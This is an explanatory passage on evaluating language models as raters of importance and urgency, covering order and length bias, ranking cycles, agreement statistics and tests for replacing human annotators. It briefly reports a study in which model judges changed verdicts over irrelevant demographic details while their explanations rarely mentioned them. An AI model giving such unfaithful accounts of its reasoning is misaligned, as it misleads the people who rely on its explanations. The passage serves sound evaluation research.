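Suppose a patient writes, "Chest tightness since this morning, worse on stairs." A padded version might read, "I wanted to get in touch because I have been having some chest tightness. It started this morning, and I have noticed that it is worse when I take the stairs." If the patient added that their father died of a heart attack at 50, that would be new information rather than padding, and it should change the rating. A relative's opinion, which changed ChatGPT Health's advice in borderline cases, is also new information.

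Measuring the effect of length takes four prompts per pair, because each item's description is padded in turn and each version is shown in both orders. For 20 items, that makes 760 prompts. If item A wins 60% of its comparisons when its own description is longer and 50% when the other item's is longer, the effect of length is 10 percentage points.

Researchers do not seem to have published a padding test for rankings by importance, so nobody knows how much length affects those rankings. The effect can also be estimated from natural variation in length, as Liu and colleagues do for answer quality. They compare two texts by the logarithm of the ratio of their lengths, so going from 50 to 100 characters counts almost the same as going from 500 to 1,000. Using natural variation works less well for importance because people write more about what matters, as editors do on homepages, and a statistical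 correction would treat part of that real signal as bias. Padding avoids this problem because it changes a text's length without changing the importance of its content.

Cutting every description to the same length, the remedy the overview suggests, is risky for the same reason. It could remove a final sentence that makes a case urgent.

### The rating scale and the wording of the question

Even when a model rates a single item, the order in which the prompt lists the levels of the scale can affect the score. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) varied the order of the five levels in a scoring guide so that each level appeared equally often in each position. An unbiased model should then choose each position 20% of the time. Given the same prompts, different models favored different positions. Averaging scores over ten orders evened out the bias, but it brought the scores closer to human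 ones only when a model was initially strongly biased.

A model's scores may also be inconsistent with each other. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models how much a person would pay for various items. If the answers are consistent, a person who would pay 40 for one item and 25 for another should want 15 to accept the second in place of the first. The researchers conclude that no single set of values can reproduce the models' answers. If the same is true of importance, the gap between an 8 and a 5 doesn't mean much.

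A stable model should give the same ranking for "How important is this?" and "How much does this matter?", because the two questions mean nearly the same thing. "Important", "urgent", "serious" and "worth attention" mean different things, so a different ranking may be correct when one replaces another. Suppose a town council is considering a burst water main, a bridge that will need replacing within ten years, and a fraud. The water main is the most urgent, and the bridge may be the most important. The fraud is serious, but it may not be worth the council's attention because the police are already investigating it.

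Such changes can be large, as they were between the two prompts in Nakayashiki and Watanabe's study of web highlights. In the housing task described below, the prompt defines a household as more vulnerable if it is more likely to need help again within two years. A caseworker who takes "vulnerable" to mean the most ill or the most at risk on the street could disagree with the model without either being inconsistent.

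Translation is a strict form of paraphrase. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave flagship models the official texts of 48 Swiss referendums in four languages and asked them to vote. GPT-5.4 was consistent across languages 98% of the time and Mistral only 50%. In German, Grok voted no on 45 of the 48 proposals and rejected progressive and conservative ones at similar rates. A model that tends to vote no can be very consistent, but its votes are weak evidence of its view of any proposal. The models agreed most with parties of the left on an abstract questionnaire, but with parties of the centre in the referendums. The questionnaire had four answer options and the referendums had two, which may explain some of the difference. Both tests measured the models' positions on issues, not how important they considered those issues.

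### Counting cycles

A model can pass a swap test on every pair and still have no consistent ranking. If it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, whichever item comes first in the prompt, no ranked list can match all three choices. These choices form a cycle, and choices without cycles are called transitive.

Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Rank?*, count cycles from the number of comparisons that each item wins. If item *i* wins sᵢ of its comparisons, the number of cycles among *n* items is

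T = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ sᵢ(sᵢ − 1)/2

Twenty items form 1,140 triples, of which at most 330 can be cycles. The coefficient of consistency, which Kendall and Babington Smith introduced in 1940, is 1 − T/330, where T is the number of cycles. It is 1 for a perfect ranking. Random choices would produce about 285 cycles and score about 0.14 instead of 0.

The coefficient depends on how far apart the contradictory items are. If a model ranks 20 items consistently except that it reverses the first two, there are no cycles, because the result is just another ranking. If instead the first item loses to the last, that one answer creates 18 cycles. The coefficient can also miss a position effect. If a model always chooses the first-listed item and a researcher builds the pairs by going down a fixed list, the model reproduces the list and scores a perfect 1. Reversing the order within each pair would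 give the opposite ranking, again with a score of 1. Randomizing the order within each pair avoids this, because the position effect then shows up as cycles.

Pokharel and colleagues asked three small models which of two emergency patients to see first and which of two homeless households is more vulnerable. They also compared the rankings from two separate runs using Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs ranked in the same order in both runs minus the share ranked in opposite orders.

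| Model | Patients, consistency | Patients, τ between runs | Families, consistency | Families, τ between runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.88 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.82 | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.93 |

Qwen had the most cycles but also the most similar rankings from run to run. This is possible because a model can repeat the same contradictions in every run, and the procedure that turns its choices into a ranking then resolves them in much the same way. Conversely, a method that picked a random order of patients each day and stuck to it all day would have no cycles, but its rankings would vary from day to day.

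For the emergency patients, a consistency of 0.90 means that about 2.5% of triples were cycles, and 0.82 means about 4.5%, compared with 25% for coin tosses. The rate stayed about the same as the researchers added cases, because many patients were similarly urgent. The nurses had put 55% of them at level 3, so about 42% of random pairs were at the same level. If the patients had been evenly spaced in urgency, cycles would have become rarer as cases were added, because most triples would have contained clear differences.

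Other studies also found that cycles cluster among similar items. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found more cycles when the models that wrote the answers were closer in ability, and more when the judge was GPT-3.5 Turbo rather than GPT-4 Turbo. In *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025), however, having the judge write out its reasoning made pairwise judgments more accurate but also produced more cycles. More information in the prompt may make decisions more consistent. *Street-Level AI* (2025), an earlier study by Pokharel and colleagues, found that models' housing decisions were inconsistent when the prompt did not state each household's risk.

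In the study by Wasson and colleagues, 36 of the 60 sets had no cycles. Random choices among seven items would be free of cycles only about once in 400 sets, so the models' choices were far from random. But only 8 of the 60 sets had a ranking that the model followed with at least 90% probability on every pair, and 6 of them came from GPT-5.2.

*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) found more consistent choices. Seven recent models chose between outcomes concerning religions, animals, countries and policies, and a single ranking fitted to some of the choices correctly predicted 94% of the rest. The two results are compatible because, if 6% of choices go against the best ranking, a set of 21 pairs will contain about one such choice on average, and one can be enough to create a cycle.

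### Averaging, budgets and Plackett–Luce models

The usual remedy for a position effect is to ask in both orders and average the results. Gatto, Seegmiller and colleagues (2026) do this in *Medical Triage as Pairwise Ranking* to sort inboxes of about 30 patient messages by urgency. Their prompt asks a yes-or-no question about which message should come first, and they subtract the probability of "yes" in one order from the probability in the other. If the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.7, the difference of 0.2 can still be used to rank one message as more urgent, even though "yes" was the likelier answer both times.

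Close cases remained hard even with averaging. In an inbox where clinicians had compared every pair of messages, MedGemma 27B was right on 95% of pairs at least four levels apart on a six-level scale, but on only 63% of those less than two levels apart. Qwen3-32B got 63% of all pairs right without reasoning and 51% with it. Gatto and colleagues suspect that reasoning exaggerates order effects, but the scoring may explain part of the drop. With reasoning, the model answered only yes or no, so two yeses produced a tie, whereas probabilities would have shown a small difference.

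Averaging over both orders cancels any overall bias toward the first or second position. If a model always chooses the first-listed item, all 190 pairs among 20 items end in ties, and there is no ranking. Averaging also makes real differences look smaller. Suppose a model would choose A over B 73% of the time without any position effect, but has a position preference that makes it choose the first of two equal items 90% of the time. It chooses A 96% of the time when A comes first and 23% when A comes second. The average is 60%, so A still ranks above B, but by a smaller margin. Liu and colleagues show that, for nearly equal items, averaging shrinks the model's response to a difference by a factor of about 1 − D², where D is the net preference for the first position. Here D is 0.8, so only about a third of the response remains.

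Averaging can create a ranking that the model never gave. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models had complete and nearly identical rankings. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, the averaged ranking matched none of those from the individual sets. The average may still be a useful summary, but it doesn't show that the model would apply that ranking to the next case.

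Researchers can go a step further and fit a Plackett–Luce model. For a full ranking, it assumes that the rater picks the top item with a probability proportional to its hidden weight, then picks the next from those that remain, and so on. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the probability of the order A, B, C is 0.5 × 0.3/(0.3 + 0.2), or 0.30. With only two items this becomes the Bradley–Terry model, which researchers can extend with a term for position:

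log-odds that the first-listed item wins = log(w₁) − log(w₂) + β

Here w₁ and w₂ are the weights of the first and second item, and β is the effect of being listed first. If β is 0, position has no effect. Estimating β together with the weights avoids the shrinkage that averaging causes. In one of the datasets that Liu and colleagues reanalysed, adding a position term moved GPT-4 ahead of an early Claude model into first place, and this matched the human votes.

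These models always return weights, even when the choices don't support a ranking. If A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, the best-fitting weights are all equal, just as they would be if the choices showed no preference. An item that wins every comparison has no finite best weight, so the size of its lead depends on the software's safeguards. These problems may be one reason pairwise choice did worst of the four formats on party manifestos.

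An importance budget avoids pairwise comparisons and the cycles they can produce, because the model gives every item its share in a single answer. But the items still appear in a list, so the researcher has to shuffle their order. How the list divides up a subject also affects the shares, as the spending lines for pensions and housing suggested. None of these remedies replaces the simplest check, which is to collect the ranking several times, with new orders and paraphrases, and report how much it changes.

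### Order effects that people share

Wasson and colleagues cite experiments in which human moral judgments also shifted with the order of the scenarios and the phrasing of the question, and they consider it unsettled whether the effects are larger in models. Pollsters can give different respondents different orders so that the effects largely cancel in the total, whereas a single run of a model reflects the full effect of one order.

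If people and models see the items in the same order and both favour the early ones, their ratings will agree more than their views of the items do. Suppose position accounts for 20% of the variation in both sets of ratings and content for the other 80%. If the content-based parts correlate at 0.50, the observed correlation is 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2, or 0.60. If those parts are uncorrelated, the observed correlation is still 0.20.

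Giving the people and the model separate random orders removes the false agreement. The correlation then falls to 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.40, which is too low because position now adds noise to both sets of ratings. Averaging each side over many orders brings it back towards 0.50. So the same underlying agreement can be measured as 0.60, 0.40 or 0.50, depending only on how the researchers arranged the lists.

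Shuffling the items cannot remove a bias that comes from the items themselves. If longer descriptions seem more important to both people and models, they will agree on the long items in any order. The severity of the examples may have had a similar effect on the ranking of moral principles. In the averaged rankings, four models put violations of physical care first and violations of loyalty last, as most people did in an earlier experiment. But in every set, people had also rated the physical-care examples as more severe than the loyalty examples. The models may have agreed with people on how bad those particular acts were without agreeing on which principle matters more. Testing that would require pairs in which the loyalty violation is more severe.

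## What agreement with human raters can show

An agreement figure alone does not show that a model is safe to use, can replace human raters, judges importance the way they do, or is right, even if the researchers shuffled the items and controlled for length and wording. People usually cite such a figure to support one of these claims.

### Missed emergencies

Suppose a model sorts 1,000 patients into emergencies and non-emergencies. Clinicians consider 50 of them emergencies, and the model misses 25 of those but makes no other mistakes. It agrees with the clinicians on 97.5% of patients. Chance agreement is 92.75%, so kappa is about 0.66. Many researchers would call that substantial agreement, even though the model missed half of the emergencies.

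The table compares it with three other imaginary models on the same patients.

| Model | Emergencies missed | False alarms | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses half | 25 | 0 | 97.5% | 0.66 |
| Cautious | 0 | 25 | 97.5% | 0.79 |
| Very cautious | 0 | 60 | 94.0% | 0.60 |
| Never reports an emergency | 50 | 0 | 95.0% | 0.00 |

The very cautious model catches every emergency but has lower agreement and a lower kappa than the model that misses half of them. Percent agreement gives the same weight to a missed emergency and a false alarm. If a missed emergency is *c* times as bad as a false alarm, the total harm is *c* × (missed emergencies) + (false alarms). This is 25*c* for the model that misses half and 60 for the very cautious one, so the very cautious one is better whenever *c* is above 2.4. Researchers can't work out *c* from the ratings and have to choose it, as Wong and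 Wong did in their harm score for triage.

Researchers should therefore report errors at the extremes separately, starting with the share of emergencies that the model misses. This share doesn't depend on how common emergencies are in the sample. If researchers had tested the first model on 500 emergencies and 500 other patients, it would still have missed half of the emergencies, but agreement would have fallen from 97.5% to 75% and kappa from 0.66 to 0.50. The share still varies with the kinds of emergencies in the sample, as ChatGPT Health's very different results on asthma and stroke showed.

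Measuring agreement on rare cases also takes a larger sample than measuring overall agreement. With 1,000 patients, the 95% interval for the 97.5% agreement runs from about 96% to 98%, but the interval for the share of emergencies missed runs from 37% to 63%, because only 50 of the patients were emergencies. Even a model that caught all 50 could have a true miss rate of up to about 6%. To show that the rate is below 1%, researchers would need about 300 emergencies with no misses. Because emergencies are 5% of arrivals, that means about 6,000 patients, unless researchers deliberately collect extra emergencies.

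The same problem arises wherever few items are important. The *San Francisco Chronicle* covered about 8% of the proposals before the city's Board of Supervisors, so a model that labeled none of them newsworthy would agree with the newspaper about 92% of the time.

### Replacing a human rater

Researchers often argue that a model can replace human raters because it agrees with them as well as they agree with each other. This comparison is misleading when the model is compared with the raters' average but the raters are compared with one another, because a human rater would also agree better with the average than with one colleague. *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026) reports that a model's scores correlated better with the average of 16 experts than pairs of experts correlated with one another. It concludes that the model tracks the experts'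 collective opinion more consistently than any single expert tracks another. But if the experts correlate with one another at 0.25, the formulas for the human ceiling imply that one of them should reach about 0.46 against the average of the other 15.

A fairer method compares the model and a person against the same group. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) uses this idea in a formal test of when a model can replace an annotator, a person who labels or rates items for research. The test needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items that they have all rated. The researcher sets one person aside, checks for each item whether the model or that person agrees better with the rest, and then repeats this for every other person.

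For example, suppose three physicians give a patient urgency levels of 2, 2 and 3, and the model gives 2. Setting aside the third physician leaves two ratings of 2. The model matches both and the third physician matches neither, so the model wins. Setting aside the first physician leaves a 2 and a 3. The model and the first physician each match one of these, so they tie, and a tie counts in favour of both.

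Each person has two scores: the share of items on which the model did at least as well as the person, and the share on which the person did at least as well as the model. The model beats that person if its share is significantly higher than the person's share minus a margin, ε. It passes the test if it beats at least half of the people, after a correction for running several significance tests at once.

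The margin reflects how much cheaper a model is than a person. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers. A model can therefore pass even if it is somewhat worse than the people it replaces. Suppose it does better than an expert on 10% of 1,000 items, equally well on 65% and worse on 25%. The model does at least as well as the expert on 75% of items, and the expert does at least as well as the model on 90%. The gap of 15 points is significantly smaller than the 20 points allowed, so the model counts as beating the expert.

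With such a margin, even the model that never reports an emergency could pass. If three clinicians agreed on all 1,000 patients, the model would tie with each of them on 950 and lose on 50, a gap of only 5 points. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. In one of their datasets, people gave 89% of the summaries the top score for consistency, and a model that always gave the top score would have passed. To correct for this, they weight the items so each category counts equally. In the hospital example, the gap would then be 50 points for the model that never reports an emergency and 25 for the one that misses half, so both would fail.

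They ran the unweighted test on ten datasets with six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with some form of prompting. Success also varied within datasets. On images of skin lesions, every model tested passed on colour, but the models struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders.

The test requires the same people to rate many of the same items. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws several human ratings for each item, replaces one with the model's, and measures how much Krippendorff's alpha changes. To pass, a model may by default increase disagreement by at most a tenth. If alpha among people is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40 and may rise to 0.44, so alpha must stay above 0.56 with the model included. Models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset, and in 95 when each model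 used whichever of five prompting methods worked best. Picking the best of five results would raise the pass rate somewhat even if the methods were equally good.

Both tests assume that the group's shared judgment is close to the truth. Calderon and colleagues prove that a model does best on their test by always giving the majority answer, or the average on a numerical scale. A model that corrected a mistake most raters shared would therefore lose points. For instance, the Swiss nurses rated most level 1 cases too low, so a model that recognized those cases would often have done worse than a nurse on this test. Researchers who have a trusted expert or an answer key can compare both the model and the people with that instead.

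The human raters also have to be reliable. Calderon and colleagues warn that a researcher could make a model look good by choosing weak raters, and recommend always reporting how well the raters agreed with each other. Omar and colleagues advise using their test only where agreement among the raters is at least 0.2. The three researchers who rated newsroom uses of AI might not have reached that level.

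Even a sound result applies only to replacing one rater, and a hospital or newsroom may want to replace all of them. Mistakes that people make independently partly cancel, whereas a model tends to repeat its mistakes. If two nurses each miss 10% of emergencies independently, together they miss only 1%. A model that misses 10% would still miss nearly 10% if it were run twice on each patient.

Agreement with a typical rater does not guarantee agreement with every group. *CulturalRiddles* (2026) found that models and people agreed about as well as people did with each other when judging answers to riddles from different cultures. But agreement ranged from a kappa of 0.65 for Swahili to 0.98 for Belarusian and Catalan. The models were also lenient towards some of the strongest systems, jointly accepting 9.0% of the answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro that people had rejected. Omar and colleagues suggest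 running their test separately for each group whose perspective matters.

### Items with more than one defensible rating

Sometimes two people disagree only because they had to pick one answer. A nurse may think levels 2 and 3 are both reasonable for a patient and choose 3, while a colleague with the same view chooses 2. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, call this condition rating indeterminacy. They recommend asking raters for a response set, meaning every answer they consider reasonable. The physicians who assessed ChatGPT Health did something similar when they accepted either of two neighbouring levels for half the cases.

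Forcing raters to choose between "important" and "unimportant" can make researchers prefer the wrong model. Suppose raters think 50 of 100 items are clearly important, 10 are clearly unimportant, and 40 could be either. Suppose also that they call all 40 important when they have to choose.

| | People | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly important | 50 | 50 | 90 |
| Either answer reasonable | 40 | 40 | 0 |
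| Clearly unimportant | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Forced choice on the 40 borderline items | Important | Unimportant | Important |
| Agreement with people, forced choice | – | 60% | 100% |
| Agreement with people, response sets | – | 100% | 60% |

Model A's judgments of every item match the people's, but it settles borderline cases the other way when forced to choose. Model B treats no item as borderline, yet its forced choices match theirs perfectly. In experiments with 11 rating tasks and nine models, Guerdan and colleagues found that validating with forced choices selected models that performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets. In the earlier version of their paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), performance can mean, for example, making the same decisions as people about which outputs to block, though the experiment in that version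 concerned toxic language, not importance.

The earlier version also separates three sources of variation in human ratings: real differences in how people interpret the item, careless errors, and the effect of having to choose one option. The mathematics assumes that everyone makes careless errors at the same rate and that people who consider the same options reasonable choose between them in the same way. The second assumption could easily fail in triage, where a cautious nurse may always pick the more urgent of two levels while a colleague picks the less urgent one. Researchers also have to decide how to compare response sets. The table counts only identical sets as agreement. If any overlap counted, a rater who marked every option as reasonable would never disagree with anyone.

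### Shortcuts and memorized answers

Two raters can also agree for different reasons. Suppose editors consider 50 of 100 stories important, and 45 of those mention a death, as do 5 of the other 50. A model that rates a story important whenever it mentions a death will agree with the editors on 90 stories, for a kappa of 0.80. Testing the model on more stories of the same kind would not reveal this shortcut, because mentions of death would predict the editors' ratings there too. But if deaths were equally common among important and unimportant stories, the model's agreement would drop to 50% and its kappa to zero.

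People may take this shortcut too. If the editors react to deaths without considering a story's wider consequences, they and the model do judge alike in a sense, but their agreement gives little reason to think that the stories they chose have the greatest consequences.

A model judge that agrees with people on one set of items can disagree with them on another. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) used a judge that had agreed strongly with people in the setting where it was first used. On newer pairs of stories, each with one story from a model that reasons before it answers, the judge picked the reasoning model's story in 98.3% of pairs, while people picked it in 55.2%. The judge also tended to give higher scores to stories with shorter sentences, but sentence length can't fully explain its choices, because in one group of 20 pairs with sentences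 of about equal length, it still picked the reasoning model's story 19 times.

All five versions of the judge had the same bias, so a majority vote of several models would not have helped. Models also agreed with each other more than with people in *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), where three models and three people scored how comprehensive some legal reasoning was. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.41 among the models and 0.09 among the people. The models' scores correlated with the people's average at only 0.16 to 0.33, and the paper concludes that the models follow a shared pattern of their own rather than human judgment. However, the people agreed so little that no model could be expected to match their average closely. If their alpha is treated as a correlation, the highest correlation a model could be expected to reach is about 0.48, and the closest model reached about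 two-thirds of that.

Models can make the same errors without using a shortcut. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared models with people who score texts against written criteria. The models erred in the same direction when a score seemed to depend on knowledge from outside the text, such as what essays by language learners are usually like. Experts who rate parties have a similar advantage over a model that has only the manifesto. The paper lists literal reading of the criteria, similar training and reluctance to give top scores as possible causes, but its results don't distinguish between them. An agreement figure may therefore partly measure whether the researchers told the model about the raters' conventions.

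Asking a model for its reasons will not reliably reveal a shortcut. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) attached irrelevant details to answers, such as the author's age, gender, ethnicity or education, then changed only those details. Some of the verdicts changed sharply, but the models' explanations rarely mentioned the details.

A model can also agree with people because it was trained on their ratings. Calderon and colleagues note that some models may have been trained on two of their datasets, which are public and popular. This problem, called data contamination, can affect any published set of cases with answers, including the practice cases in the Emergency Severity Index handbook. A model that has memorized the right level for a case may not recognize the same emergency in a new patient. Researchers can reduce the risk by using unpublished cases, using ratings that people gave after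 the model's training ended, or rewriting the cases so that the memorized answer is no longer correct.

### Changing the facts but not the wording

Rewriting the descriptions also helps to detect shortcuts. The tests of order, length and paraphrase don't change the facts, so a model that ignored the descriptions and gave every item the same rating would pass all of them. Researchers also need tests that change a relevant fact and keep almost everything else the same.

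Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, built such a test from 30 descriptions of moral and immoral acts. They took these from a larger set of 464 on which GPT-3.5's ratings had correlated with people's at 0.95. They changed a few words in each description, sometimes only one letter, so that its meaning changed. These are four of the results, with negative numbers for acts that the raters considered wrong:

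| Change to the description | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to "shame" him → to "shave" him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Closing the elevator on an elderly "neighbor" → an elderly "mosquito" | −2.36 → 1.22 | −3.47 → −3.28 |
| Paying off debts before buying things for oneself → before buying food for one's children | 2.56 → −0.32 | 3.70 → 3.81 |
| Copying a classmate's exam answers → a classmate's notes | −2.24 → −1.27 | −3.80 → −2.37 |

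In the first three cases, people's ratings changed but GPT-4o-mini's hardly did. It still rated closing the door on a mosquito almost as bad as closing it on a neighbour. In the fourth, the model's ratings changed more than people's did. Schröder and colleagues argue that we can expect models to respond as people do to text that resembles the training data, but not to text that is similar only in meaning.

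Another possible explanation is that some of the new sentences look like misprints. A model that treats "shave" as a typo and rates the corrected sentence would give the same ratings. People also disagreed more about the reworded versions of these four acts than about the originals. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and larger or newer ones may do better.

Researchers could test judgments of importance in the same way. A severe headache that built up over two days is usually less alarming than one that reached full strength in two seconds, which can be a sign of bleeding around the brain. A council's plan to close one of its 12 libraries is a smaller story than a plan to close 11 of them. People should rate both versions too, so that researchers can compare how far their ratings move with how far the model's do. The test should also include changes that don't matter, such as moving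 the council's meeting from Tuesday to Thursday, so that a model can't do well by reacting to every edit.

### From agreement to correctness

A model that passed all of these tests and reached the same judgments as people for the same reasons would be a good guide to what those people find important. To conclude that these things *are* important, we need a further premise, either that the people are right or that their view is what makes something important.

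If raters can be wrong, their agreement with a model only sets limits on how often the model is right. Suppose raters answer a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time, and a model agrees with them on 90% of items. The model is right 90% of the time if the raters were wrong in every disagreement, but only 70% of the time if they were right in every one. A model that always agreed with the raters would be right exactly 80% of the time, so it could not improve on them.

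On one view of importance, raters can't be wrong in this way, because to be important is to matter to someone. "How important is housing?" then has no complete answer until we specify to whom. A tenant facing eviction and a homeowner without a mortgage may give different answers without either making a mistake. If someone asks a model what tenants care about, tenants' answers are the standard, and a model that gives a different answer is wrong. If the question names no one, a difference between a model and a group of people shows that the model's answer doesn't represent that group, but it isn't an error. Whether the answer represents any other group has to be checked separately. A model that matches the average of two opposed groups may represent neither.

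This view still leaves room for error, because people can be misinformed about the things they care about. A parent who ranks a new playground above the town's water supply may reverse the order after learning that the water contains lead. If what matters to people is what they would care about with better information, a model could disagree with their stated priorities and be right. Researchers could check this by giving people the missing facts and asking them to rank their priorities again.

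On another view, some priorities are mistaken whatever anyone thinks of them. Someone who knows all the facts and still treats a scratch on a car as more important than a child's difficulty breathing has made a mistake. Whole professions can also have the wrong priorities. In the mid-nineteenth century, many doctors saw no need to wash their hands before delivering a baby. A model that matched their ratings would have agreed with the best-qualified people available and still helped to spread fatal infections.

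If this view is correct, either the model or the people may be wrong when they disagree, and a better agreement statistic can't determine which. Researchers need evidence from outside the ratings, such as what happened to the patients or an argument that would convince the raters. Disagreements can then be the most useful part of a comparison, because they show where to look for such evidence. But the chance that people are wrong is a poor defence of a model that often disagrees with them, since the model is usually at least as likely to be wrong.

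The two views suit different tasks. An infection gets worse regardless of anyone's opinion, so a triage rating can be wrong even if every nurse agrees with it. People still have to decide which outcomes to count, though. A story's newsworthiness depends much more on its audience. Deciding whether housing or pensions should come first in a national budget involves both what citizens want and what they may owe people too young to vote.

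Many users, though, only need a model to agree with particular people, not to be right in any deeper sense. A political scientist who wants another million sentences coded by the Manifesto Project's rules needs a model that agrees with the project's trained coders, whether or not the parties' priorities are wise. An editor who wants software to pick the press releases she would have picked can judge it by her own past choices.

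In narrow tasks like these, where the people involved accept the standard, agreement may be enough, provided that new items resemble those in the test and rare, serious errors are reported separately. This reasoning no longer holds when someone uses the scores for a different purpose, for example if a publisher uses the filter trained on one editor's choices to select news for readers in another city.
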